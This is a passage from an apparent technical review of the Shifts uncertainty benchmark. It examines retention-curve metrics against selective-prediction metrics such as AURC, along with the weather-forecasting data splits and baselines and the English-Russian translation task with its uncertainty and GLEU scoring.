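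The idea should carry over to Shifts tasks that use squared errors. One would redraw the retention curve with each predicted variance in place of the squared error. If the variances are right and the test set is large, the two curves should nearly coincide. Variances 100 times too large would raise the new curve a hundredfold but leave R-AUC unchanged.

Calibration matters most when someone has to set a threshold in advance. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this for language models by tuning the threshold to a range of target error rates and averaging the distance between each target and the error rate on test data. A model can have an excellent area score and still miss its target error rate. Shift makes this more likely because a threshold tuned on familiar data may let through far more errors on shifted data.

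### The perfect and free expert

The retention curve assumes that the expert is always right and costs nothing. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but their effect on a comparison between models depends on how they fail.

Suppose the expert's average error is h no matter how hard the case is, and each handover adds a penalty of c in the same units. When the model keeps a share r of the predictions, the curve rises by (1 − r)(h + c). The area under it rises by (h + c)/2 for every model, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if experts struggle with the same cases as models, such as the ambiguous T-junction. When a model hands such a case to the expert, the original curve counts it as having no error, even though the expert hasn't solved it either.

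A sensible user would hand over a prediction only if its expected error exceeds h + c, so these values also affect how many predictions to hand over. The area score doesn't help find this threshold. *Soft Dice Confidence* (Borges, Pacheco and Silva, 2024) distinguishes two traditions in research on models that may decline to predict. One assigns a penalty to each rejection, and the other limits the error or the share of rejections. The two are mathematically equivalent, but limits are usually easier to specify than penalties.

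It also matters how much an expert is given at a time. An expert can take over one weather forecast without looking at the others. In the lesion task, the expert is given single points of a brain scan, and Borges and colleagues object that a specialist would still have to examine the whole image.

### Criticism from research on selective prediction

Selective prediction, the study of models that can decline to predict, uses the risk-coverage curve as its standard tool. Coverage is the share of predictions the model keeps, and selective risk is the average error among them. The Shifts curve instead divides the error of the kept predictions by the total number of predictions. With four predictions left in the example, Shifts divides 5.5 by five and gets 1.10, whereas selective risk divides it by four and gets 1.38. Random scores therefore give the full error rate at every level of coverage,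 as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) equals the mean error instead of half of it. The half-mean-error check therefore requires knowing which kind of curve a paper used.

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence, because those errors stay in the sum while the denominator shrinks. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this weight. Under AURC, an error on a prediction more confident than 99% of the others counts 4.6 times as much as the average error, compared with just under twice as much under R-AUC (calculated from the formulas for the two metrics).

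A few high-confidence errors can reverse a comparison based on AURC. Traub and colleagues compared a method called DeepGamblers with the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout on the CIFAR-10 photographs. DeepGamblers had better accuracy and ranked its errors better, but dropout had the better AURC. Most of the difference came from a handful of DeepGamblers' 446 errors, which it made with high confidence on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. AURC may therefore amplify the effect of labelling mistakes.

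Traub and colleagues' replacement for AURC, called AUGRC, divides by the full sample size. They note that this corresponds to the error-retention curve in Shifts, so their main objection to AURC doesn't apply to R-AUC. When they compared 13 uncertainty scores using AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets. Most papers still report AURC, and their rankings of methods may not carry over to Shifts.

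For tasks with right-or-wrong predictions, they also derive a formula that separates accuracy from ranking exactly:

AUGRC = (1 − D) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy, and D is the probability that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a correct one. Solving for D with the published precipitation scores gives about 0.70 for the ensemble and 0.67 for a single model. Slightly more than half of the ensemble's improvement in R-AUC came from better predictions, and the rest came from better ranking of predictions by uncertainty.

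*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application* (2019) recommended AURC over measures that only test whether a score separates right from wrong predictions, because those measures ignore how accurate the model is and how much work it leaves to people. R-AUC also accounts for both. Zhou and colleagues discuss the criticism of AURC by Traub and colleagues but continue to use it. They treat AURC as a weighted average of errors that can also serve as a training objective, and show that estimates from a finite sample are generally biased but approach the true value as the sample grows.

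Whether the extra weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on what one wants to measure. A patient whose scan the model has accepted wants to know the selective risk, which is how often accepted predictions are wrong. Traub and colleagues agree that selective risk suits this purpose at a fixed threshold. The Shifts curve measures the total error of a hospital that uses the model and its doctors together, so R-AUC seems the better choice for the benchmark.

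R-AUC still has a related weakness when errors have no upper limit. In the five-prediction example, the error of 9 makes up 62% of the total, so R-AUC depends heavily on where that prediction ranks by uncertainty. A few extreme squared errors could have the same effect on a real test set.

### One area or one threshold

The area under a curve averages over every possible split of work between model and expert. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected quality of a model when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. Similarly, R-AUC is the average error of model and expert together at a random retention level. In practice nobody chooses the level at random, and the organisers' aim of rejecting at most 5% excludes 95% of the range that R-AUC covers.

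The difference can affect which model looks best. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a model that does better than a rival when it keeps 50–70% of cases but worse when it keeps 80%. It scores better on area under the curve but would be the wrong choice for a clinic that keeps 80% of cases. This happened in the paper's own experiment with Monte Carlo dropout.

Several recent papers therefore report results at fixed points on the curve. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will fail, sets an error tolerance of 5%, 10% or 20% and reports the largest share of answers a system can accept without exceeding it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares error rates at equal coverage, partly because models trained to decline questions on their own have only one coverage level and so no curve.

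Traub and colleagues reply that a single threshold is too narrow for developing methods, since a method may look good at one threshold and poor at another. As a compromise for applications, they propose measuring the area over only the relevant range. For Shifts, that would be the area under the error-retention curve from 95% to 100% retention, which the organisers did not report.

Ties are a smaller practical problem. If many predictions have the same uncertainty score, the area can depend on their order in the file. *ShiftGuard* avoids this in AURC by using the expected result of a random order within each tied group. For R-AUC, giving every tied prediction the average error of its group before summing is enough.

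Neither kind of curve can distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones if it counts only right and wrong. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for AURC: two systems can have errors in the same places on the list, and so the same area, while one makes its serious errors with greater confidence. AURC can even give a better score to the system that is worse when errors are weighted by their consequences. R-AUC accepts any measure of error, so a researcher who knows the consequences can include those weights. The standard Shifts measures don't include them. Squared error penalizes a forecast two degrees too warm the same as one two degrees too cold, although near freezing only the forecast that is too warm would leave a road crew unprepared for ice.

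## Predicting weather in unseen seasons and climates

In the weather task, a machine learning model combines and corrects forecasts from physics-based models to predict either the air temperature two metres above the ground or a class of cloud and precipitation. Yandex uses the same data for its live weather service. Malinin and colleagues chose the task partly as a substitute for medicine and finance, where tabular data also drifts over time and represents some groups poorly, but large datasets are hard to obtain.

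### The records and the two targets

The 10 million records are spread evenly from 1 September 2018 to 1 September 2019. The true values come from about 8,000 weather stations, each reporting roughly every three hours. Stations are dense in populated areas and sparse in places like the Sahara and the polar regions.

Most of the 123 features are outputs of three forecast models: the Global Forecast System (GFS), the Canadian Meteorological Center's global model (CMC), and the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), which Yandex ran on its own servers with a finer grid. These outputs include temperature at many heights, wind, humidity, pressure, cloud cover and snow depth. A few other features describe the place, such as its altitude, usual temperature and the height of the sun.

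Four more columns hold the time, latitude, longitude and climate type, which the baselines don't use as features. *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network*, a 2025 paper that reuses the data to test robustness, reports 127 features, which equals 123 plus these four. If its models used all 127, their inputs included information about the shift that the baselines' inputs did not, and the two sets of scores are not comparable.

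The organisers count a temperature prediction as acceptable if it is less than one degree off, because most people can't feel a smaller difference. Bondarenko (2021), in *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning*, notes that the recorded temperatures are accurate only to within one degree. An error in a recorded temperature can therefore change whether a prediction counts as acceptable.

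The nine classes of the second target are clear sky and the eight combinations of two cloud levels (partly cloudy or cloudy) with four precipitation types (none, rain, sleet or snow). The classes are very unequal in size, and always predicting the most common one would be right for 34% of the evaluation set. The training set contains two invented rows, filled with average feature values, so that every class has at least one example, but a model can learn nothing useful about a class from such a row.

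### How the organisers divided the data

The canonical partition separates the data by date and by climate. The climate types are the five main ones in the Köppen classification: tropical, dry, mild temperate, snow and polar. Each record has the climate type of the nearest point on a half-degree map for 2010.

| Set | Dates | Climates | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | Tropical, dry, mild temperate | 3,129,592 |
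| Development, matched | Same | Same | 50,000 |
| Development, shifted | 8 July to 1 September 2019 | Snow | 50,000 |
| Evaluation, matched | Same as training | Same as training | 561,105 |
| Evaluation, shifted | 14 May to 8 July 2019 | Snow (525,967), polar (50,659) | 576,626 |

The shifted evaluation data begin five weeks after the training period ends, earlier than the shifted development data. Malinin and colleagues measure distance by time of year, so they still regard the evaluation data as the larger shift. The development data include late August, which is close to the early September start of the training period, whereas the evaluation data run from May to July, in the middle of the season missing from the training set. Because the data cover a single year, they can test a change of season but not a slow drift over several years. Polar records make up only 9% of the shifted evaluation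 set, so a model could do badly on them with little effect on its score.

Yandex Research's *Weather Prediction*, the competition's page for this task, describes a different split from the one in the table, with 111 features and training data up to 1 July 2019. Bondarenko's account of the competition describes data with 123 features and a climate shift, and it reports baseline scores that agree with those in the 2021 paper, so the published results are for the split in the table.

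The matched sets contain the three climates in almost the same proportions as the training set, which suggests that the organisers drew them at random from the same pool. Random splits of weather data can overstate a model's performance. In *RainCheck* (2026), a study of rainfall in Bangladesh, a random split put about 80% of the other stations' records for any forecast day into the training set. A model given only calendar and station information could then learn that day's weather. It reached an AUC of 0.889, higher than that of any model the researchers tested on later years, including those that also used the previous week's rainfall.

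The Shifts features leave out the date and coordinates, which makes stations and days harder to identify. But altitude and usual temperature together may identify a station, and the three forecasts partly identify the day. Scores on matched data are therefore probably somewhat inflated, though the published results don't show by how much.

### The baselines

CatBoost is a software library for gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Malinin and colleagues trained ten CatBoost models for each target, with different random seeds. Each temperature model predicts a mean and a variance and has 20,000 trees, whereas the default is 1,000 according to Bondarenko. The organisers also trained FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, and tested it alone, with Monte Carlo dropout, as an ensemble, and as an ensemble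 combined with the CatBoost models.

The table gives their results for temperature on the evaluation set. The last two columns, calculated from the published scores, extend the earlier comparison with random ranking to all six models.

| Model | RMSE, matched (°C) | RMSE, shifted (°C) | R-AUC | R-AUC with random ranking | Reduction from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, single | 1.60 | 2.60 | 2.320 | 2.33 | Under 1% |
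| CatBoost, ensemble | 1.52 | 2.37 | 1.335 | 2.00 | 33% |
| FT-Transformer, single | 1.62 | 2.40 | 1.386 | 2.10 | 34% |
| FT-Transformer, dropout | 1.59 | 2.34 | 1.321 | 2.02 | 35% |
| FT-Transformer, ensemble | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.168 | 1.84 | 37% |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 | 2.25 | 1.151 | 1.82 | 37% |

A single FT-Transformer's variance ranks errors about as well as the disagreement among ten CatBoost models, whereas a single CatBoost model's variance ranks them poorly. A few extreme errors can't fully explain the poor CatBoost result, because the results are similar on F1-AUC, which does not weight errors by size. The single CatBoost model's F1-AUC is 43.4%, and random scores would give it an estimated 41% to 43%, based on its F1 at 95% retention.

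By the same estimate, only about 45–49% of the CatBoost ensemble's predictions are acceptable under the strict one-degree rule. F1-AUC doesn't start to fall for a perfectly ranked model until that share reaches 56%, so this flaw in the metric matters little for temperature.

### Why the single CatBoost model ranks so badly

Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, reran the CatBoost baselines on the development set and measured their calibration. They sorted the predictions into bins by predicted variance and, in each bin, divided the gap between predicted and actual error by the predicted error. This ratio averaged 3.55 for a single model and 1.08 for the ensemble.

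A bin where the model overstates its uncertainty has a value of at most 1, so an average of 3.55 means the single model was badly overconfident. If it was overconfident in every bin, its errors were on average about 4.6 times as large as its variance implied. The ensemble was also overconfident, by a factor of roughly two on the same assumption.

Overfitting is a likely cause. With 20,000 trees, a model may fit its training data so closely that its training errors, from which it learns the variance, are far smaller than its errors on new records. Training with fewer trees and measuring R-AUC on the development set would test this.

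The precipitation results suggest that the problem is the learned variance, not boosted trees in general. On that task, a single CatBoost model gives a higher uncertainty score to a wrong prediction than to a correct one about 67% of the time, which is close to the 70% for a single FT-Transformer (both calculated from the published accuracy and R-AUC).

### What ensembling contributed

An ensemble of ten CatBoost models reduced R-AUC by 42% compared with a single model. For FT-Transformer, the reduction was 16%, and nearly four fifths of it came from better predictions. The CatBoost gain was large mostly because the single model's variance estimates were so poor. Ensembles did better than single models on every measure, as Malinin and colleagues say, but the reduction is likely to be nearer 16% for a model that already has a working variance estimate.

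Malinin and colleagues also infer from these results that dropout gives better uncertainty scores than a CatBoost ensemble. The evidence for this is thin, because the two have almost the same RMSE on the full evaluation set (2.01 and 2.00) and their R-AUC differs by about 1%. Still, one network with dropout, which needs only one training run, matched ten CatBoost models.

Combining the two ensembles lowered R-AUC by only 1.5% compared with FT-Transformers alone, and raised RMSE very slightly on shifted data. The two kinds of model seem to have made mostly the same errors, even though different kinds might be expected to make different ones.

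The neural network's advantage appears mainly under shift. A single FT-Transformer is slightly less accurate than a single CatBoost model on matched data but 0.2 degrees more accurate on shifted data. Bondarenko, whose neural networks won the competition's weather track, argues that decision trees can't extrapolate. Beyond the range of its training data, a tree repeats the prediction it makes at the edge of that range, while a network can continue a trend.

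His illustration is a small synthetic example, and the weather data only partly match it. The shifted records are warmer on average than the training records because they come from the northern summer. But the training set includes the tropics and the southern summer, so it already contains warm records. More likely, the shifted records contain unfamiliar combinations of features, such as a high summer sun over a place that is usually cold. Trees may handle those badly too, though the synthetic example doesn't show it.

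### Which measure finds errors and which finds shift

The organisers compared an ensemble's uncertainty measures on two jobs: finding errors (F1-AUC) and detecting shift (ROC-AUC). Both scores are percentages.

| Target and measure | Type of uncertainty | F1-AUC, CatBoost | ROC-AUC, CatBoost | F1-AUC, FT-Transformer | ROC-AUC, FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: total variance | Total | 52.36 | 65.99 | 53.77 | 65.03 |
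| Temperature: variance of the means | Knowledge | 49.81 | 78.32 | 51.83 | 68.78 |
| Temperature: EPKL | Knowledge | 50.40 | 79.90 | 53.58 | 67.67 |
| Precipitation: confidence | Total | 58.22 | 66.20 | 58.95 | 30.68 |
| Precipitation: entropy | Total | 57.89 | 66.76 | 58.55 | 70.37 |
| Precipitation: mutual information | Knowledge | 56.99 | 83.44 | 55.68 | 76.46 |
| Precipitation: EPKL | Knowledge | 56.96 | 83.59 | 55.59 | 76.43 |
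| Precipitation: reverse mutual information | Knowledge | 56.93 | 83.68 | 55.51 | 76.36 |

Total uncertainty is better for finding errors because many errors are not caused by unfamiliar data. A sky on the border between partly cloudy and cloudy is hard to classify in any climate. About 29% of the CatBoost ensemble's total squared error on temperature comes from matched records (calculated from the published RMSE and set sizes).

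The same ambiguity makes shift harder to detect, because it raises total uncertainty on both matched and shifted records. Disagreement between models excludes most of this ambiguity and rises instead on unfamiliar inputs, such as records from a polar station in June.

The FT-Transformer ensemble predicts temperature better than the CatBoost ensemble, and its uncertainty estimates are better at identifying its errors. But disagreement among its members is a much weaker sign of shift than disagreement among CatBoost's. A team might reasonably use the FT-Transformer ensemble for forecasts and a CatBoost ensemble to detect unfamiliar conditions.

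The FT-Transformer's ROC-AUC for confidence in the table is probably a mistake. It is 30.68%, far below chance, while the value for entropy is 70.37%, and the two measures nearly always agree. A missing minus sign would explain the gap, because reversing the sign of the score turns 30.68% into 69.32%, about one point from entropy. The same problem appears for the two ensembles combined and on the development set, where 35.46% would become 64.54%, close to the 65.48% for entropy. The F1-AUC values for confidence look normal, so the error seems to affect only the shift-detection column.

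### Total variance is not always best for errors

The result for finding temperature errors depends on the metric. Lakara and colleagues calculated the CatBoost ensemble's R-AUC on the development set for four measures:

| Measure | R-AUC | F1-AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the predicted variances | 1.419 | 49.5 |
| Variance of the means | 1.287 | 50.1 |
| Total variance | 1.271 | 52.2 |
| EPKL | 1.227 | 50.5 |

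Total variance has the best F1-AUC, but EPKL, a measure of disagreement, has the best R-AUC. R-AUC depends most on the largest errors, which may be concentrated in the shifted data, where disagreement is informative. F1-AUC measures error only by whether a prediction is within one degree, and ordinary noise matters more there.

The published ensemble baseline also appears to mix two uncertainty measures. Malinin and colleagues state that they used total variance, but their R-AUC of 1.227 on the development set matches EPKL in the rerun, while their F1-AUC of 52.20% matches total variance. Anyone comparing a new method with the baseline should calculate R-AUC with both measures, because the choice alone changes the result by about 4%.

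Disagreement adds a good deal to total uncertainty in this task. Adding it to the average predicted variance lowered R-AUC from 1.419 to 1.271. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020), the source of the CatBoost method, had found that knowledge uncertainty contributed little to total uncertainty in boosted trees. The unfamiliar inputs in that paper came from an unrelated dataset rather than a real change in conditions, so the weather data are a more relevant test for forecasters.

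Lakara and colleagues also propose their own score, which gives the ensemble an R-AUC of 0.584, less than half that of EPKL. The improvement is almost certainly not real. Their formula includes the squared difference between a value x and the predicted mean. If x were the model's own prediction, that term would be zero for a single model, and the score would rank predictions much as the variance does, with an R-AUC near 1.89. But they report 0.774 for a single model, so x must be the true temperature, which is unknown when the forecast is made.

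The precipitation measures all treat mistakes as equally serious, so confusing rain with sleet counts the same as confusing a clear sky with snow. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) tests uncertainty measures for classes with a natural order, using ensembles of ten CatBoost models among others. A measure based on variance across the ordered classes gave the best balance between detecting wrong predictions and detecting predictions that were far off. The nine weather classes have only a partial order, so such a measure would need adapting.

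### Retraining with more climates and seasons

The CatBoost ensemble's RMSE is 0.85 degrees higher on shifted data than on matched data, partly because the model has never seen the shifted conditions. The rest of the gap may exist because northern summers in snowy and polar climates are harder to predict, even for a model that has seen them. To find out whether season or climate matters more, Malinin and colleagues retrained CatBoost on four training sets. The table shows the ensemble's results for each training set, all on the same evaluation data.

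| Experiment | Training data | Shift that remains | RMSE, matched (°C) | RMSE, shifted (°C) | Accuracy, matched | Accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Canonical set | Season and climate | 1.52 | 2.37 | 68.2% | 46.7% |
| B | A plus other climates | Season | 1.53 | 2.26 | 67.1% | 50.4% |
| C | A plus other dates | Climate | 1.52 | 2.16 | 67.6% | 50.2% |
| D | A plus both | None, according to Malinin and colleagues | 1.55 | 2.04 | 66.7% | 53.0% |

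On shifted data, the mean squared error of the ensemble's temperature predictions fell by 0.51 with the extra climates, by 0.95 with the extra dates and by 1.46 with both, almost exactly the sum of the two. An unfamiliar season therefore raised this error nearly twice as much as an unfamiliar climate. For precipitation, the two lowered accuracy by about the same amount, 3.7 and 3.5 points.

The climate result is less certain than the season result. A single CatBoost model did not improve with the extra climates alone (its RMSE went from 2.60 to 2.62), but they did help once it also had the extra dates.

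### How much of the gap is shift

The gap in mean squared error between shifted and matched data is 3.31 in experiment A and 1.76 in experiment D, so training on all climates and dates removed about 47% of the gap. It removed 42% of the gap in RMSE and 36% of the gap in precipitation accuracy. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least half of the apparent damage from distribution shift occurs because the shifted data is harder to predict.

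That reading probably overstates the difficulty of the data. One reason is that the "no shift" label for experiment D may be inaccurate. As described, the training set adds snowy and polar climates from the original dates, and the original climates from the later dates. It would then still lack summer data from snowy climates, which is what the evaluation set tests. Part of the remaining gap would therefore come from a shift to a new combination of season and climate.

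The other reason is the random split. If overlapping stations and days make the matched error too low, the initial gap is too wide, and part of the gap that remains in experiment D is due to neither shift nor difficulty.

The amount of training data also changes from one experiment to the next. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) controls for size when measuring the effect of time order by comparing two training sets of equal size, one in date order and one shuffled. A similar control here would use the same number of records in all four experiments. However, size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the error on matched data rose slightly as the training set grew.

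A forecaster could not easily have removed even the removable part of the gap, because the extra dates in experiments C and D apparently include the weeks of the test itself, and data from the coming summer don't exist yet. A forecaster could train on the previous summer, but the dataset covers only one year. Researchers who want to study time alone can use *TabReD* (2024), a collection of industrial tables with splits by date, which includes a newer temperature dataset of 605,000 records.

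The Shifts data allow a more direct check on difficulty because their features include the GFS forecast of temperature at two metres. GFS was not trained on the Shifts training set, so the canonical partition does not create a distribution shift for it. If its raw error also rises sharply between the matched and shifted evaluation sets, the shifted weeks and places are hard to forecast by any method. If its error barely changes, most of the gap is specific to the machine learning models.

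## Translating informal English into Russian

In the translation task, a model learns mainly from news and parliamentary text, and the shifted test data are comments from the discussion site Reddit. Malinin and colleagues chose the task because services such as Google Translate and Yandex Translate often receive slang, profanity, poor grammar and emojis, but developers usually train them on more standard language.

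### The news and Reddit sentences

The training set is the free English-Russian corpus from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation conference.

| Set | Source | Sentence pairs | Average English length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | WMT'20 corpus | About 62 million | 23.9 |
| Development, matched | News (Newstest'19) | 1,997 | 24.5 |
| Development, shifted | Reddit (MTNT) | 1,362 | 17.2 |
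| Evaluation, matched | News (GlobalVoices) | 3,000 | 25.1 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Reddit, newly collected | 3,063 | 16.1 |

MTNT is a collection of noisy Reddit comments that WMT used for a 2019 task on robustness. That task paired English only with French and Japanese, according to *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (2019), so Yandex's translators had to write the Russian versions. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) explains that MTNT kept only the "noisiest" comments, such as those with unknown words. For the evaluation set, Malinin and colleagues collected 100,000 new comments with the MTNT crawler, split them into sentences, drew 3,500 at random and discarded single words and lines without letters. They mention no filter for noise, so the evaluation sentences may be less noisy than the development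 ones.

Professional editors corrected the English grammar and spelling before translation but kept the informal style. The translators worked from the corrected text, while the models receive the original. A model therefore has to interpret "cuz" as "because", but it is scored against a translation of text in which that was already corrected. *CUNI System for the WMT19 Robustness Task* (2019) reports that MTNT's own translators were instead told to keep the noise of the source.

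The Yandex Translate team also gave the Reddit sentences seven labels: punctuation, spelling, capitalisation, fluency (such as missing prepositions), slang, emojis, and tags such as "r/username". A sentence can have several labels. There are no labels for profanity or switching between languages, which the 2019 robustness task also lists as difficulties. The baseline tables don't separate scores by label, so they don't show which problem harms performance most.

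### Uncertainty about a whole sentence

A temperature forecast has one true value, but a sentence usually has several good translations. The words also depend on each other. A typical translation model writes from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the source and the words it has already written. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

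Here x is the English sentence, y the translation and L its length. Calculating the exact entropy would require the probability of every possible translation, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ translations of length 20. The baseline instead uses beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step and ends with five candidate translations. Its uncertainty score is the negative log-likelihood, −ln P, averaged over the five.

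Longer translations tend to have lower probabilities because more word probabilities are multiplied together. If every word has a probability of 0.8, a ten-word translation has a probability of 0.11 and a twenty-word one 0.012. Malinin and Gales therefore divide the log-likelihood by the length, which gives -0.22 for both. Malinin and colleagues don't mention this step in the Shifts paper, but they probably took it, because otherwise the model would tend to look more certain about the shorter Reddit sentences than about the news.

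Malinin and Gales tested which sentence scores find poor translations, using ensembles of ten models trained to translate English into German or French. They measured success by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) gives the general formula:

PRR = (area for the uncertainty score − area for random ranking) / (area for perfect ranking − area for random ranking)

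A random ranking scores 0% and a perfect one 100%. Ranking translations by the probabilities of the words the ensemble wrote scored 45.8% for German and 39.0% for French. Entropy over all the words it could have written at each position scored only 28.1% and 25.9%. Malinin and Gales explain that the unused words carry little information about whether the translation is good. The best measure of knowledge uncertainty scored 28.9% and 32.4%. The Shifts baseline's use of log-likelihood is consistent with these results. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that plain log-probability was more informative than earlier methods of detecting hallucinated translations.

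### Scoring five candidate translations

The benchmark's most familiar quality measure is BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU is designed for whole collections of text and is unstable for single sentences. A retention curve requires an error for each sentence, so Malinin and colleagues use GLEU, a similar measure that works on single sentences. Two measures share the name GLEU, one from research on correcting grammar and one from Google's translation system. The 2021 paper cites both without giving a formula, so it is best to use the organisers' code to get comparable scores.

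Expected GLEU (eGLEU) averages the GLEU of all five candidates, weighted by the model's confidence in each. Maximum GLEU (maxGLEU) takes only the best candidate. In this invented example the weights add up to 1, as the benchmark requires:

| Candidate | Confidence | GLEU | Confidence × GLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 30 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 40 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 25 | 3.0 |
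| 5 | 0.08 | 15 | 1.2 |

The eGLEU is 27.2 and the maxGLEU is 40. The error for the retention curve is 100 − 27.2 = 72.8. If the model had put all its confidence in its first choice, eGLEU would have been 30, so a model doesn't necessarily score higher by spreading its confidence across several plausible translations.

The paper describes the confidence weights as the exponential of the negative log-likelihood, rescaled to add up to 1. That formula would give the least likely candidate the most weight, so the organisers presumably exponentiated the log-likelihood itself.

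### How well the baseline translates

The baseline is an ensemble of three Transformer-Big models, which use a standard neural network design for translation. The table shows the ensemble's evaluation scores and the average scores of its members.

| Measure | News, single | News, ensemble | Reddit, single | Reddit, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 29.52 | 30.08 | 21.00 | 21.54 |
| eGLEU | 30.39 | 30.88 | 23.19 | 23.60 |
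| maxGLEU | 36.19 | 36.82 | 29.35 | 29.88 |

Malinin and colleagues attribute the lower Reddit scores to atypical language. But the Reddit data also differ from the news data in subject, sentence length and how the references were produced, which may explain some of the drop. The ensemble's BLEU differs by 2.65 points even between the two news sets. A cleaner test would run the same model on the original Reddit sentences and on the editors' corrected versions, with the same references for both.

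Over the whole evaluation set, the ensemble's maxGLEU is 6.1 points above its eGLEU, while ensembling added only 0.4 points of eGLEU. The organisers conclude that better ranking of the five candidates could improve translations significantly. But even when all five translations are equally good, one will nearly always happen to share more words with the reference and score above the average. No ranking method could recover that part of the gap. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) deals with generating candidates for reranking efficiently.

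### Detecting Reddit text and finding poor translations

The ensemble's uncertainty separates Reddit from news with a ROC-AUC of 80.10%, but it is much less useful for finding poor translations. It lowers R-AUC by only about 5% compared with random ranking, and single models, with an R-AUC of 34.80, do no better. The next table compares the ensemble's results on the development and evaluation sets; all rows except ROC-AUC and R-AUC are calculated from the published scores.

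| | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| eGLEU gap between news and Reddit | 12.1 | 7.3 |
| ROC-AUC | 69.30% | 80.10% |
| R-AUC with random ranking | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| R-AUC | 32.87 | 34.57 |
| Reduction from ranking | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Reddit text is easier to detect in the evaluation set, although it does less harm there. Detection also contributes little to R-AUC. A detector that flagged every Reddit sentence and no news, but ranked sentences at random within each group, would have an R-AUC of 35.5. This is worse than the ensemble's because many news sentences also have low GLEU and some Reddit sentences have high GLEU. At the ensemble's actual ROC-AUC, separating the two sources would account for only about 30% of its improvement over random ranking. The rest comes from ranking sentences within each source.

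The 5% reduction makes the ranking look worse than it is, because most translation errors are similar in size and even a perfect ranking could not reduce R-AUC by much. The F1 scores allow a rough estimate of how good the ranking is. The ensemble's F1 at 95% retention is 0.36, which suggests that about 21% or 22% of its translations count as acceptable. With that share, F1-AUC would be about 0.27 for a random ranking and 0.58 for a perfect one. The ensemble scores 0.38, roughly a third of the way from random to perfect. Its ROC-AUC for detecting shifted data is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. On the development set both figures are about 40%, so the ensemble is better at detecting shifted data than at finding errors only on the evaluation set.

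These scales are not strictly equivalent, but other work has found the same conflict between the two goals. *Rainproof* (2022) reports that common shift detectors tended to reject text that the model translated well and keep some that it translated poorly, which lowered the average quality of the remaining translations. Detectors based on the model's own uncertainty mostly avoided this.

Some kinds of shift are easier to detect than others. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) found that a model's average log-probability barely changed on the 500 Wikipedia segments furthest from its training data, going from −0.440 to −0.445. With Monte Carlo dropout, it fell from −0.592 to −0.685. On Shifts, log-likelihood from a single model already gives a ROC-AUC of 79.18%, and the ensemble adds less than a point, so the shift to Reddit text seems to be detectable even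 with one model.

Knowledge uncertainty might detect the shift even better, but the translation baseline reports only total uncertainty. When Malinin and Gales gave their English-German ensemble French sentences, it copied the words into its output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower for French than for English, and its ROC-AUC was at most 27%, while reverse mutual information, a measure of knowledge uncertainty, reached 79.6%. The advantage depends on the shift, and it was much smaller for transcripts of spoken English, which are closer to Reddit comments. There, total uncertainty reached 74.1% and reverse mutual information 75.0%.

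### The effect of a single reference

GLEU compares each candidate with one Russian translation, so a good translation in different words gets a low score. If the model was rightly confident in that translation, the benchmark counts this as a failure of its uncertainty estimate. Malinin and Gales give this as the reason uncertainty estimates were better at detecting errors in speech recognition, where there is only one correct transcript. Their best measure had a PRR of 66–72% on three speech datasets, compared with 39–46% for translation.

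A simple model shows how large the effect could be. If uncertainty and error both follow bell curves, PRR equals the correlation between them. Suppose GLEU has a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, and its mistakes are unrelated to uncertainty. A score with a true PRR of 58% would then appear to have a PRR of 35%, which is enough to explain nearly all of the difference between detection and error finding on the evaluation set. The 0.6 is only an illustration, because the 2021 paper has no human ratings of the baseline's translations, which would be needed to calculate the actual correlation.

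Using a single reference can also make uncertainty estimates look better than they are. Russian has many ways to say "idk", so a model may divide its probability among several good translations and appear uncertain. The reference contains only one of them, so GLEU is likely to be low as well. The high uncertainty then counts as detecting an error, even though the translation was fine. A single reference could therefore make the estimates look better or worse than they are, and only human ratings or several references per sentence would show which.

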